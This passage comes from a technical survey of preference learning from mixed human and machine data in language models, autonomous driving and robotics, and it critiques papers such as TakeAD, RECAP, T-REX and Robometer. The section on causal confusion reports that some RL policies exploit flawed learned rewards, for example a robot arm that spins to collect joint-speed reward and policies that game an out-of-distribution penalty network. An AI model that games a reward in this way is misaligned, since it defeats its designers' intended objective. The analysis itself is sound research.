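Cho and colleagues generated the preference labels for these segments without human raters. They trained a separate policy until it succeeded every time, then used its *critic*, the network that estimates future reward, to compute each segment's regret. In each pair, they marked the segment with the lower estimated regret as preferred. These labels favor a method that assumes raters judge by regret, just as labels based on partial return would favor a method that adds up rewards.

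It's also unclear which kind of regret the critic measured. Regret in their sense requires $Q^\pi$, the value if the weak policy stays in control, and estimating that would normally take a separate critic for each behavior policy. The paper describes a single critic from a policy that always succeeds. Such a critic would ordinarily estimate the return that the successful policy could still get, which is closer to optimal advantage.

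The experiment doesn't show that human raters produce likelihood mismatch, whether its labels follow regret or optimal advantage. If the labels follow regret, they break CPL's assumption by design, so CPL's poor results are weak evidence about real raters. If they follow optimal advantage, they fit CPL's assumption, and CPL shouldn't need policy labels. Its poor results would then have some other cause, such as noisy labels or too little data for the network to generalize well.

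### Language models as a second test

The main follow-up so far is on language models, and it comes from an overlapping group. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, add a reference policy to the method and call the result RePO. Its score for a step is

$$\alpha\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_t)}+\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{t+l})}{\mu(o_{t+l})}\right)$$

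where $o_t$ is the text at step $t$ of $T$, $\mu$ is the behavior policy, and each probability depends on the text before it. Without the look-ahead, this is DPO's score, so the connection with DPO is cleaner than in PPL.

Kim and colleagues had four related language models write answers and saved the probability of every token. These probabilities are a complete policy label. They then trained two models on about 16,000 pairs. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 are automated tests in which another model judges the answers.

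| Method | AlpacaEval 2, smaller model | AlpacaEval 2, larger model | Arena-Hard, smaller model | Arena-Hard, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.9 | 32.9 | 23.4 | 44.5 |
| RePO with pseudo-labels | 35.0 | 51.7 | 26.6 | 59.9 |
| RePO with real labels | 36.6 | 55.1 | 27.1 | 60.1 |

Real labels helped a little each time, but most of the gain over DPO didn't require them. KTO, the method for unpaired labels that EMPlan adapted for driving, uses no information about the source, yet it scored 30.4 and 63.9 on Arena-Hard, beating both versions of RePO.

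In a second experiment, a single model wrote all the answers to a set of math problems. On grade-school problems, pseudo-labels did better than real ones by 0.2 points for the smaller model and 0.45 for the larger. Labels could add little because all the answers came from one source.

These results are consistent with policy labels mattering less in text than in control. They also strengthen the suspicion that much of PPL's advantage in the robot tasks came from the form of its loss. The four source models belong to one family, so real labels might correct more in a more varied mixture.

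Kim and colleagues also note that language models from different families divide text into tokens differently, so their probabilities can't be matched directly. The researchers used pseudo-labels when they trained Llama models on answers from another family. Combining robot data from several laboratories would raise the same problem with actions. No one seems to have independently replicated PPL on robots yet, and it has not been tested with human raters.

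### What raters expect to happen next

Whether mixed data need policy labels depends largely on what raters imagine happening after a segment ends. CPL assumes that they picture the best possible continuation, and PPL assumes that they picture what the actual behavior policy would do. A rater who sees two short clips without knowing which policies made them can't reliably picture what those policies would do next. She might guess from the clips, since a robot that wobbles while reaching for a mug will probably wobble while lifting it.

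*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which people's preferences changed when researchers influenced their beliefs about an agent's abilities. This result contradicts the assumption that raters always imagine the best continuation, but it doesn't directly support PPL's assumption. The researchers suggest that raters may picture the agent's current policy as they perceive it, similar agents they have seen before, or the best that such an agent could do.

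A rater's beliefs about the driver could decide which of two clips of a car approaching a crossing the rater prefers. In one clip the car is still coasting 20 meters away, and in the other it is already braking hard. A rater who trusts the driver may prefer the coasting car because it will probably stop smoothly. A rater who has just watched the same software miss a pedestrian may prefer the hard braking. Both raters are judging the same movements, and labeling the clips with the policy that produced them would correct for the difference only if the label matched what each rater believed about the driver.

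*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* argues that raters should have accurate beliefs about what the agent can do. Engineers could encourage this by showing raters several complete drives by a policy before asking them to judge short clips. They could also let each clip run until the car has stopped or passed the pedestrian. Longer clips take more time to rate, but they remove much of the guesswork about what the driver did next.

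## Takeovers and corrections, where human and machine share one trajectory

A safety driver, like a rater watching a short clip, has to guess what will happen next. Suppose a planner is still letting the car coast 20 meters from a crossing when a pedestrian steps off the curb. The driver doesn't expect the car to stop in time, so she brakes. The log then contains the planner's actions up to the takeover and hers afterward, and hers start from a position and speed that resulted from the planner's actions. The log also shows when control changed hands, so every action can be labeled, at least roughly, as the planner's or the driver's.

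Engineers can make a preference pair without driving the scene again. They feed the state in which the driver braked back into the planner's network and record the action it would have chosen, in this case coasting. Braking becomes the preferred action and coasting the rejected one.

The human's action and the machine's action belong to the same state, which is rare when engineers compare separate drives. Differences between starting situations therefore can't influence the label, and the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels, as DPO requires. The label is also better justified than when every human trajectory is marked as preferred, because here a person objected to what the machine was doing.

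The pair still compares human behavior with machine behavior, though, and the human side is always the preferred one, so training can also reward human habits such as sharper braking.

### What takeovers leave out

People take over late. At 50 kilometers an hour, a car travels 14 meters in the second a driver might need to notice a problem and react. The preference pair then compares two responses to an emergency, while the planner's mistake, failing to slow down earlier, is in the log before the takeover. It is useful for the planner to learn to brake hard 20 meters from a pedestrian, but it would be better to learn to start slowing gently at 34 meters.

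People also miss some dangers and tolerate others, so the absence of a takeover is weak evidence of approval. Suppose 5% of moments are dangerous, and a driver takes over in 60% of those and 2% of the rest. A moment with a takeover then has a 61% chance of being dangerous, while a moment without one still has a 2.1% chance. The uncorrected driving contains 40% of all dangerous moments. Driving that is merely slow or annoying may never cause a takeover.

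Corrections often differ from ordinary driving. A person who has just grabbed the wheel may brake hard or swerve back into the lane, and a planner that copies many such moves could start making them on quiet roads. The takeover also hides what the planner would have done next, so an unnecessary correction looks the same in the log as one that prevented a crash.

The states in the log depend on both drivers. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, write the combined behavior policy as

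$$\pi_b(a\mid s)=\pi_n(a\mid s)\,\big(1-I(s,a)\big)+\pi_h(a\mid s)\,G(s)$$

where $\pi_n$ is the machine's policy and $\pi_h$ the human's. $I(s,a)$ is 1 if the person would reject action $a$ and 0 otherwise, and $G(s)$ is the probability that the machine proposes an action the person rejects.

For example, suppose the driver takes over whenever the planner coasts near a pedestrian, and then brakes 90% of the time and swerves 10% of the time. The table shows how her data change as the planner improves, even though she does not change.

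| Planner's own choice | Braking in the data | Swerving in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes 40%, coasts 60% | 94% | 6% |
| Brakes 90%, coasts 10% | 99% | 1% |

Corrections of an early planner therefore give little information about the mistakes of a later one, which may also reach states that the early one never did. The formula also doesn't account for late interventions, because it assumes that the person blocks every bad action before the machine carries it out. In a real log, a second or more of coasting would come before the braking.

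### TakeAD: a program as the safety driver

In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a driving planner on preference pairs from takeovers in a simulator. The expert that takes over is PDM-Lite, a program that follows hand-written rules and reads the exact positions of all road users from the simulator, while the planner has only camera images. PDM-Lite completes 83% of the 220 simulated routes in Bench2Drive on time and without violations.

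Liu and colleagues run the planner on the kinds of routes where it scores badly, while PDM-Lite computes its own actions in the background. PDM-Lite takes control for two seconds if it predicts a collision, or if its steering command differs from the planner's by more than 0.2. The researchers then discard takeovers in which PDM-Lite itself crashed, left the route or got stuck.

A program doesn't get distracted, but its triggers can still miss faults. A car that fails to move off after a stop isn't about to hit anything, and its steering may be fine, so PDM-Lite would rarely correct it. The planner still has this fault, so Liu and colleagues need a hand-written rule that presses the throttle when the car has stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead. They attribute the fault to the planner's inability to tell a red light from a green one, which is plausible, but takeovers with these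 triggers would provide few examples of moving off in any case.

Training alternates between two stages. The first is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), an older method that adds the corrections to the original demonstrations and imitates both. The second uses SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference policy. The planner chooses from a list of 4,096 paths and from short lists of throttle, brake and steering commands. With $y_w$ for the expert's choice and $y_l$ for the option to which the planner currently gives the highest probability, the loss is

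$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\big)+\log\sigma(-\gamma)$$

Both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are 0.1. The rejected option changes as the planner learns, so it always reflects the planner's current mistake. Once the expert's choice becomes the planner's own first choice, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the same, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training. This limits the damage that a cross-source pair can do, because training can't keep widening the gap between the expert's habits and the planner's. (Liu and colleagues credit the last term with preventing unnecessary updates, but it is a constant and only sets the minimum to zero.)

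The table gives the share of successful routes and the driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for violations. The middle three rows appear to cover a single round of training.

| Training | Driving score | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Before takeover data | 61.82 | 25.35% |
| Imitation only | 63.64 | 29.82% |
| Preference pairs only | 63.44 | 33.18% |
| Imitation, then preference pairs | 65.85 | 34.88% |
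| Four rounds of both | 71.39 | 40.83% |

The best earlier planners in the comparison reached a driving score of 64.22 and a success rate of 35.01%. TakeAD's score also rose from 68.17 to 76.67 on a separate test with hidden hazards, for which it had no extra training.

Liu and colleagues conclude that neither imitation nor training on preference pairs is sufficient by itself. The driving score supports this conclusion, but preference pairs alone provide 7.8 of the 9.5 percentage points gained in the share of successful routes. Imitating first adds the other 1.7 points, or about four routes out of 220, and the paper gives no margins of error.

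It's harder to say how much of the gain comes from the takeovers. The four rounds added nearly 27,000 samples from PDM-Lite, whereas the original demonstrations came from a different expert program, so some of the improvement may come from more data or a second teacher. Liu and colleagues don't test training on the same amount of ordinary driving by PDM-Lite, which would separate these effects from that of the takeovers.

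Human takeovers on real roads are less consistent than PDM-Lite's. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses these imperfect takeovers without treating the driver's path as the right answer. It trains a scorer to evaluate possible positions in a scene, then uses the scores to refine the path that the driving model learns from. Unlike a DPO-style loss, the method doesn't need the model's probabilities for whole trajectories.

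### Carrying one correction forward

A supervisor may react late because she has to imagine where the machine is heading. Cai and colleagues show her the predicted path on a screen. Once a second, software predicts the next ten steps, assuming the car repeats its current action. If the path ends in a crash, she can take over before the danger develops.

Predictive Preference Learning uses the same kind of prediction again in training. When the person chooses $a_h$ and the machine would have chosen $a_n$, the method stores that preference for the current state and for the next $L$ predicted states. At 10 meters a second, the vehicle travels one meter per step. With $L=4$, if the person brakes 20 meters from the crossing, the method also stores a preference for braking over coasting at 19, 18, 17 and 16 meters, without asking the person about those positions.

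These extra labels cover places that the machine would probably reach without help, but the person's action was meant for the state in which she made it. A gentle brake that works at 20 meters is too weak at 10. A slight turn of the wheel that takes the car around a parked van may steer it into the van's side a second later. Cai and colleagues express the trade-off as a bound on how far the trained policy can fall short of the human's expected total reward $J$:

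$$J(\pi_h)-J(\pi_n)=O\big(\sqrt{\epsilon+\delta_{\mathrm{pref}}}+\delta_{\mathrm{dist}}\big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the remaining training error, $\delta_{\mathrm{pref}}$ measures how badly the copied labels fit the predicted states, and $\delta_{\mathrm{dist}}$ is the difference between the states in the preference data and those the policy visits. A longer horizon raises $\delta_{\mathrm{pref}}$ and lowers $\delta_{\mathrm{dist}}$.

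The bound explains the direction of the trade-off but can't be used to choose $L$. In the full version, the label error is divided by $\beta$, which is 0.1 in the experiments, so even with no training error the bound becomes weaker than the trivial one once $\delta_{\mathrm{pref}}$ exceeds about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers found the best horizon by trial. In the driving simulator it was four steps, or 0.4 seconds, and longer horizons eventually made the policy worse.

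Five university students with driver's licenses supervised the training in that simulator, MetaDrive. Each interactive method had 10,000 steps, including those the machine drove.

| Method | Steps driven by a person | Success in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive Preference Learning | 2,900 | 76% |
| Proxy value propagation | 4,900 | 46% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 3,800 | 36% |
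| Plain imitation | 20,000 | 0% |

People driving by themselves succeeded 95% of the time. Training with the new method took only 12 minutes.

In another experiment, a trained network replaced the person and used the same rule for every method to decide when to take over. Predictive Preference Learning reached 80% after 6,000 steps, while the best rival reached 56% after 10,000. Earlier takeovers therefore can't explain the whole advantage, and much of it must come from how the method learns from takeovers.

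An ablation with the network as supervisor helps explain why. The full method succeeded 81% of the time. Imitating the corrections without any preference loss gave 42%, and the preference loss without imitation gave 4%. A variant that also imitated the supervisor's action at the predicted states scored only 36%. At those states, the supervisor's action seems to work much better as the preferred option in a comparison than as an example to imitate, since a gentle brake at 16 meters may be the wrong amount of braking but is still better than coasting.

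In two simulated robot tasks, again with a network as supervisor, the method succeeded 80% of the time at wiping a table and 51% at fitting a ring over a peg, compared with 58% and 35% for the best competing method. All of these experiments were simulated, which makes predicting the next second relatively easy. A simple formula that treated all other traffic as stationary still gave 78% in the driving test, which is reassuring, though other cars don't move very far in 0.4 seconds. Cai and colleagues also assume that the supervisor always knows the best correction, which they acknowledge is a limitation.

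### Marking the moments before a takeover

The two methods above learn from what the machine would have done after the person took control. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses what the robot did just before the takeover. An operator watches a robot arm and corrects it with a handheld controller. Software labels the robot's last 10 actions before each takeover as undesirable and everything else, including the corrections, as desirable.

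Xia and colleagues developed Action Preference Optimization partly in response to *GRAPE* (2024), which applies preference optimization to whole robot trajectories, using both successful and failed attempts. They object that GRAPE needs paired trajectories under the same conditions, which they call infeasible in the real world. For example, after a robot knocks over a cup, nobody can restore the exact scene for a second attempt.

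RoboArena's evaluators reset hundreds of real scenes closely enough to compare policies, and GRAPE's own evaluation includes real robots, so "infeasible" is too strong. But someone has to put the objects back every time, and small differences remain. The objection is also weaker for single actions, because TakeAD's approach of computing the network's action in the state where a person made a correction gives a matched pair without any reset.

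Action Preference Optimization avoids pairs by training on its desirable and undesirable actions with the KTO loss. Xia and colleagues add weights because the robot's network chooses among numbered action codes, and the probability of a code doesn't show how far the resulting movement is from the right one. They compute $w$, each sample's share of the total movement error in a training batch, and set the weights of desirable and undesirable actions to

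$$\lambda_D=1-e^{-\beta_D w},\qquad \lambda_U=e^{-\beta_U w}$$

A desirable action gets more weight when the network's prediction is far from it, and an undesirable action gets more weight when the prediction is still close to it. The researchers also turn off the penalty for the gripper's command in undesirable actions, because a robot that misses a hole may be holding the part correctly and shouldn't be trained to let go.

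The 10-action window is a crude way to find the mistake. Xia and colleagues recorded their real-world demonstrations at 20 actions a second, and at that rate the window lasts half a second. If an operator needs a full second to react, the original error falls outside the window and counts as desirable. If the operator reacts immediately, the window includes actions that were fine. The method also treats every other uncorrected robot action as desirable, just like an expert demonstration, even though the lack of a takeover is much weaker evidence that an action was good. The researchers didn't measure how late their operators took over or test other window lengths.

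For the main comparison, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, on 300 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. They then collected 50 trajectories with human corrections for each task.

| Method | Coffee task | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before corrections | 44% | 40.5% |
| DAgger | 42% | 39.0% |
| DPO with artificial mistakes | 52% | 37.0% |
| GRAPE's trajectory-level loss | 54% | 41.5% |
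| KTO without the new weights | 48% | 44.5% |
| Action Preference Optimization | 60% | 48.0% |

The paper reports an average of 43.5% for KTO, but KTO's results on the four tasks average 44.5%. Nearly all of the gain over KTO comes from the coffee task. The two methods tie on two of the other tasks and differ by 2 points on the third, so the evidence for the new weights is weak, though the evidence for using desirability labels is somewhat stronger.

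DPO's poor result provides little evidence about pairs from takeovers. The researchers made its rejected actions by adding random noise to the network's predictions, so the pairs contained no mistakes that the robot had made. GRAPE's loss was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers chose its preferred and rejected examples by the timing of takeovers and not from matched attempts.

Another experiment gives clearer evidence that imitating corrections can damage ordinary behavior. Xia and colleagues changed the position, background or texture of objects in three tasks, then fine-tuned the policy on 20 corrected trajectories from the new conditions and 20 original demonstrations. On the original tasks, the average success rate fell from 39.3% to 30.7% with DAgger but rose to 45.3% with Action Preference Optimization. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy probably helps,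 since the rate stayed at 39.3% with plain KTO.

On a real robot that fits a square piece onto a stick, 20 corrected trajectories raised success from 65% to 85%, and from 25% to 55% when the stick was in an unfamiliar position. With GRAPE's loss, success was 75% and 40%, respectively. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the two losses differ by only two or three successes.

### Demonstrations, rollouts and corrections in one dataset

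The robotics company Physical Intelligence combines all three kinds of data. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. Its training method, RECAP, sorts actions mainly by how much they helped, whoever performed them, and doesn't use preference pairs.

To judge this, the researchers train a second network to estimate $V(o)$, the negative of the number of steps left until success, with a large penalty for failure. Each step costs one point, so $r=-1$ until the attempt ends. The advantage of an action is

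$$A(o_t,a_t)=\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'}+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

with $N=50$ after the initial training. Suppose the network estimates that a robot is 1,000 steps from finishing an espresso. If it estimates 900 steps after the next 50, the advantage is $-50-900+1000=50$, because the robot saved 50 steps more than expected. If the robot fumbles the filter handle and the estimate rises to 1,200, the advantage is −250.

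Actions whose advantage is above a threshold for the task get the text label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The policy learns to imitate all of them, with the label as an extra input, and engineers always enter the positive label when the robot is in use. Bad actions can therefore stay in the dataset without leading the robot to repeat them. A good action counts the same whether it came from a person or an old version of the policy.

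Amin and colleagues mark every human action as positive when they first fine-tune the model on demonstrations of a task. They also mark every correction as positive, whatever the advantage network estimates. They call this treatment of corrections reasonable if experts always correct well, but warn that taking over disrupts the task, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections can't improve subtle qualities such as speed.

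Marking all corrections as positive makes the labels depend partly on whether a person or the policy acted. Suppose 100 corrections and 100 autonomous actions come from similar states, and 30 of the autonomous actions have a positive advantage. People then supply half of the actions but 77% of the positive ones. When given the positive label, the policy may learn to move like a teleoperator, including any hesitation just after a takeover.

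On espresso and varied laundry, RECAP more than doubled the tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations. On a simpler laundry task, two other reinforcement-learning methods performed far worse than RECAP with the same data.

The experiments don't isolate how much the corrections contributed. For box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with takeovers. The number of boxes per hour dropped after the first round and had doubled after the second. For T-shirts and shorts, the researchers used no corrections, and output still rose by 50% after two rounds of autonomous attempts on four robots. Each round had 300 attempts, either per robot or in total (the wording is ambiguous). In a stricter folding test, also without corrections, the robot learned to stop leaving the collar face down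 and succeeded 97% of the time. Corrections may matter more for hard tasks that a robot rarely finishes alone, but nobody has run the box experiment without them.

Takeovers also affect the advantage estimates for the robot's own actions. The value network learns from how recorded attempts ended, and some ended well only because an operator stepped in. If a robot drops a cup and the operator puts it back, the attempt may still count as a success. The network then learns to treat a dropped cup as a delay of a few seconds, even though the drop would have ended the attempt without the operator.

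## Reward models trained on trajectories of mixed quality and origin

RECAP's value network could learn how much fumbling a filter handle sets back an attempt because its training data included fumbles. Reward models also need examples of bad attempts, because successes alone provide little evidence about what makes an attempt worse. The mixture of trajectories that causes trouble for DPO can therefore help when engineers train a separate reward model.

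### Learning from a ranking

An early example is T-REX, short for trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) take a few demonstrations ranked from worst to best and train a network $\hat r_\theta$ to score individual states. A trajectory's score $\hat R_\theta(\tau)$ is the sum of its states' scores. The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry one, added up over all pairs in which $\tau_w$ ranks above $\tau_l$:

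$$-\sum_{(\tau_w,\,\tau_l)}\log\sigma\big(\hat R_\theta(\tau_w)-\hat R_\theta(\tau_l)\big)$$

A dozen demonstrations form only 66 pairs, so researchers usually train on thousands of random pieces, each labeled with the rank of the demonstration it came from. Some of these labels are wrong, because a poor demonstration can contain a good stretch. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains a policy to maximize the learned reward.

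Suppose the demonstrations show a simulated robot running at 1, 2 and 3 meters per second, and the faster runs rank higher. Imitation produces something like the average run, or at best a copy of the fastest one. The ranking also shows which runs are better, and a reward that rises with speed fits it. A policy trained on that reward might reach 5 meters per second, well above any demonstration. The slower runs are necessary because the ranking would contain no information about speed if all three runs had the same speed.

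For Atari games, the demonstrations came from 12 checkpoints of a single policy saved during training. The reward network's input was the screen with the score hidden. The final T-REX policies beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. In Breakout, T-REX averaged 221 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration and 13 for plain imitation. In Hero, the exception, it scored 0, compared with 13,235 for the best demonstration.

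Some of these results make the method look better than it is. The published figures are for the best of three training runs, which can only be identified using the true score. T-REX's largest gain was in Q\*bert, where the learned reward predicted true scores poorly. The policy had learned to score points repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. In the simulated robot tasks, the researchers also added a hand-written penalty for large motor forces, which may have prevented some strange behavior that the learned reward would have allowed.

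T-REX can work with imperfect rankings. Paid raters ordered between 63% and 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. In the robot tasks, Brown and colleagues also tried ranking trajectories only by when the learner produced them, counting later ones as better. This mostly worked about as well as the true ranking. These labels depend only on the policy version, which is harmless as long as newer versions really are better.

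### Rankings made with noise

D-REX, the successor to T-REX, doesn't need ranked demonstrations. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) first train a policy to imitate unranked demonstrations. They then replace some of its actions with random ones, at several rates, and rank rollouts with fewer random actions above rollouts with more. As in T-REX, they train a reward model on the ranked rollouts and use that model to train a new policy.

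D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. With a single demonstration of a simulated running cheetah, it earned about five times as much reward as the demonstration. In Pong it lost by 9.5 points on average, though the demonstrator had won by 3.7. A reward model for a video game could succeed just by rewarding survival, so the researchers also trained policies that earned one point for every step they stayed alive. D-REX did better than these policies in every game except Pong.

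*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that D-REX assumes that demonstrations are of one kind and that performance declines steadily as noise increases, and that these assumptions may not hold in more complex tasks. The decline was nearly steady in all nine tasks that Brown and colleagues measured, but the objection is reasonable for driving, where added noise might improve a poor planner. For example, a few random presses of the throttle might help a planner that stays stopped at a green light.

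The D-REX paper also gives a condition that guarantees improvement on the demonstrator. Let $J$ be the expected total of the true reward, $\pi^*$ the best policy, $\hat\pi$ the learned policy and $\mathcal{D}$ the demonstrations. The learned policy beats the demonstrations if

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\mathcal{D})>\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the room for improvement. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how much the learned policy's behavior differs from the best policy's, and $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state. With a discount of $\gamma=0.99$, the condition multiplies that error by 200. The largest error may also occur in a state that no trajectory in the pool ever reached, and comparisons within the pool may provide very little information about such states.

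### Features that accompany quality

In the three ranked runs, the faster robot might also swing its arms more. A reward for arm swing then fits the ranking as well as a reward for speed, and a robot trained on it may stand still and swing its arms. More comparisons won't distinguish the two rewards if speed and arm swing always rise together in the pool. Brown and colleagues prove that ten random comparisons are enough to rule out 99.9% of the possible rewards, but they acknowledge that nobody can draw such comparisons in practice.

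*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this *reward confusion*, a form of *causal confusion*, in which a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the real cause. It mentions a similar failure in the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right during training and agents can learn to run right instead of collecting the coin.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested for the problem systematically. They added different amounts of random action to an expert policy, much as in D-REX, to produce 324 trajectories for each simulated task. They used the true reward to label all 52,326 pairs of trajectories, so the labels contained no errors. They trained a reward model on these pairs, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on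 the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success, policy from true reward | Success, policy from learned reward | Learned reward of the first policy | Learned reward of the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 83% | 10% | 3.4 | 45.0 |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 99% | 60% | 124 | 277 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 97% | 1% | 10.3 | 16.6 |

The last two columns show that, in every task, the learned reward is higher for the policy that does the task badly. The reinforcement-learning algorithm therefore optimized the learned reward as intended, and the fault was in the reward model.

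In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Good trajectories in the pool had slightly higher joint speeds, so the model learned a small reward for joint speed, which the robot could collect without limit by spinning. In the feeding task, most trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front, and the policy moved the spoon toward the back of the patient's head, and even behind it.

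### Why test accuracy misses the fault

A single variable is enough to reproduce the feeding error. Let $d$ be how far the spoon is in front of the mouth, in centimeters, with negative values behind it. The true reward is $-|d|$, and the model has learned $-d$. If every trajectory in the pool stays in front of the mouth, the two rewards are identical on that pool, and the model ranks every test pair correctly. But a spoon 30 centimeters behind the mouth has a true reward of −30 and a learned reward of +30.

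Tien and colleagues tested their reward models on new trajectories generated in the same way as the training trajectories. Test accuracy therefore measures how well a model ranks trajectories of that kind. Reinforcement learning maximizes the learned reward, so it tends to find states outside those trajectories where the model overestimates the reward.

On states from the comparison pool, a reward model trained with a noisy simulated rater was closer to the true reward than one trained on perfect labels (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165). On states that the policies visited during reinforcement learning, it was farther away (0.164 against 0.130). One reward model with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to a worse policy than another with 98.5%.

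Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It didn't help with feeding, because the spoon's position matters there and the model had only learned the wrong function of it. Hiding a relevant input was worse. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the policy brought an empty spoon to the mouth and succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the model could observe it. (The main experiment also gave the model full information but reached only 60%, so the setups must differ in some other way.) A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed that information in this task.

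Two obvious remedies failed. The first used a separate network to recognize states unlike those in the pool and subtracted a penalty for visiting them, but the policies learned to exploit that network too. This is only weak evidence against the penalty used in RLHF, which limits departures from a reference policy. The second remedy added comparisons with 10 fresh rollouts in each of 50 rounds. The policies remained poor even though test error stayed very low, but the researchers call this experiment preliminary.

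### When the learned reward is good enough

T-REX and D-REX worked well with the same loss, so causal confusion doesn't always ruin a policy. One reason may be that some rewards are simple to learn. On the running cheetah task, which appears in all three studies, Tien and colleagues' reward model scored the expert about as high as the learned policy, or higher, when trained on at least 7,140 pairs. They attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the model's inputs. Scratching an itch requires contact, a new contact point and limited force all at once, and the model failed to learn this combination even from the largest dataset.

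In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) present more direct evidence in favor of test accuracy. They trained models to score robot videos from 1 to 5 for progress, measured the models' errors on held-out videos, and then used each model to train policies on three simulated tasks. More accurate reward models gave better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

The two results are compatible. Lee and colleagues compared models at very different stages of training, including one with no training on the task. Held-out error is good for telling a bad model from a decent one, but it may not distinguish models that all score above 95%. Lee and colleagues' reinforcement-learning method also adjusts the random input of a policy that has already learned from demonstrations, which tends to keep the robot's movements close to familiar ones. Tien and colleagues, by contrast, trained their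 policies from scratch.

### Reward models for many robots

Newer reward models are meant to work on robots and tasks that were not in their training data. They start from vision-language models and take a video and an instruction as input. Most of the available training data are demonstrations, so examples of failure are scarce.

Lee and colleagues turn videos of successful robot episodes into examples of failure. For instance, they keep a video of a robot picking up a cup but change the instruction to "pick up the spoon", or they cut the video off before the robot finishes. These methods produced most of the examples in their training set of 45,000 episodes, which were drawn from Open X-Embodiment and RoboArena. Changing the instruction is a good defense against source shortcuts because the same images appear with both a high score and a low one, so a model can't infer the score from the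 camera, the robot or the operator's habits. But these videos contain no real mistakes, such as a dropped cup.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, train on comparisons as well as progress scores. Their dataset has just over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people, including failed attempts by learned policies. The model watches two videos and predicts which one does the task better. It also estimates progress at every frame of the first video, and that estimate serves as the reward when a robot learns. No person labels the pairs, which come from three procedures:

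| Kind of pair | Preferred video | Where the two videos come from |
|---|---|---|
| Different outcome | The success, or the attempt with more progress | Datasets that include attempts of varied quality |
| Different task | The one that matches the instruction | The same dataset half the time, two datasets otherwise |
| Rewound video | The original | One recording, partly played backward for the rejected version |

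Liang and colleagues' claim that the comparisons impose an order across robots seems too broad. The pairs that deliberately cross datasets compare different tasks, so they teach the model which video matches an instruction. The pairs that compare quality share an instruction and come from collections that mostly feature one robot each, so few pairs, if any, would show one robot doing a task better than a different robot.

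The two trajectories in a quality pair often come from different policies. The RoboArena pairs compare two learned policies, so both trajectories are machine-generated. In the simulated LIBERO tasks, the successes are clean replays of demonstrations, and the failures are replays with random noise added to every action. A model could separate these by their jitter, much as a discriminator can separate human from simulated traffic by smoothness.

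For half of the different-task pairs, the researchers take both videos from the same dataset so that the model can't rely on a laboratory's visual cues. They also reduce every video to eight frames so that the model can't use length as a sign of quality. Where people stopped recording at inconsistent times, progress scores would be unreliable, so the researchers use the data only for comparisons.

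### Results on unseen robots

The main test uses new recordings from three universities, in six scenes that appear in no model's training data. Three of the robots are also absent from Robometer's training data. Each model ranks failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. The ranking score is Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one. The first column of numbers measures whether estimated progress rises steadily during successful attempts, which is an easier test.

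| Training | Progress within successes | Ranking of attempts | Average reward gap, success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress scores only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

This is good evidence for mixed data. Comparisons helped even when all the recordings were successes, and adding failures helped further. The first measure barely changed, so a test using only successful demonstrations would have missed almost all of the improvement.

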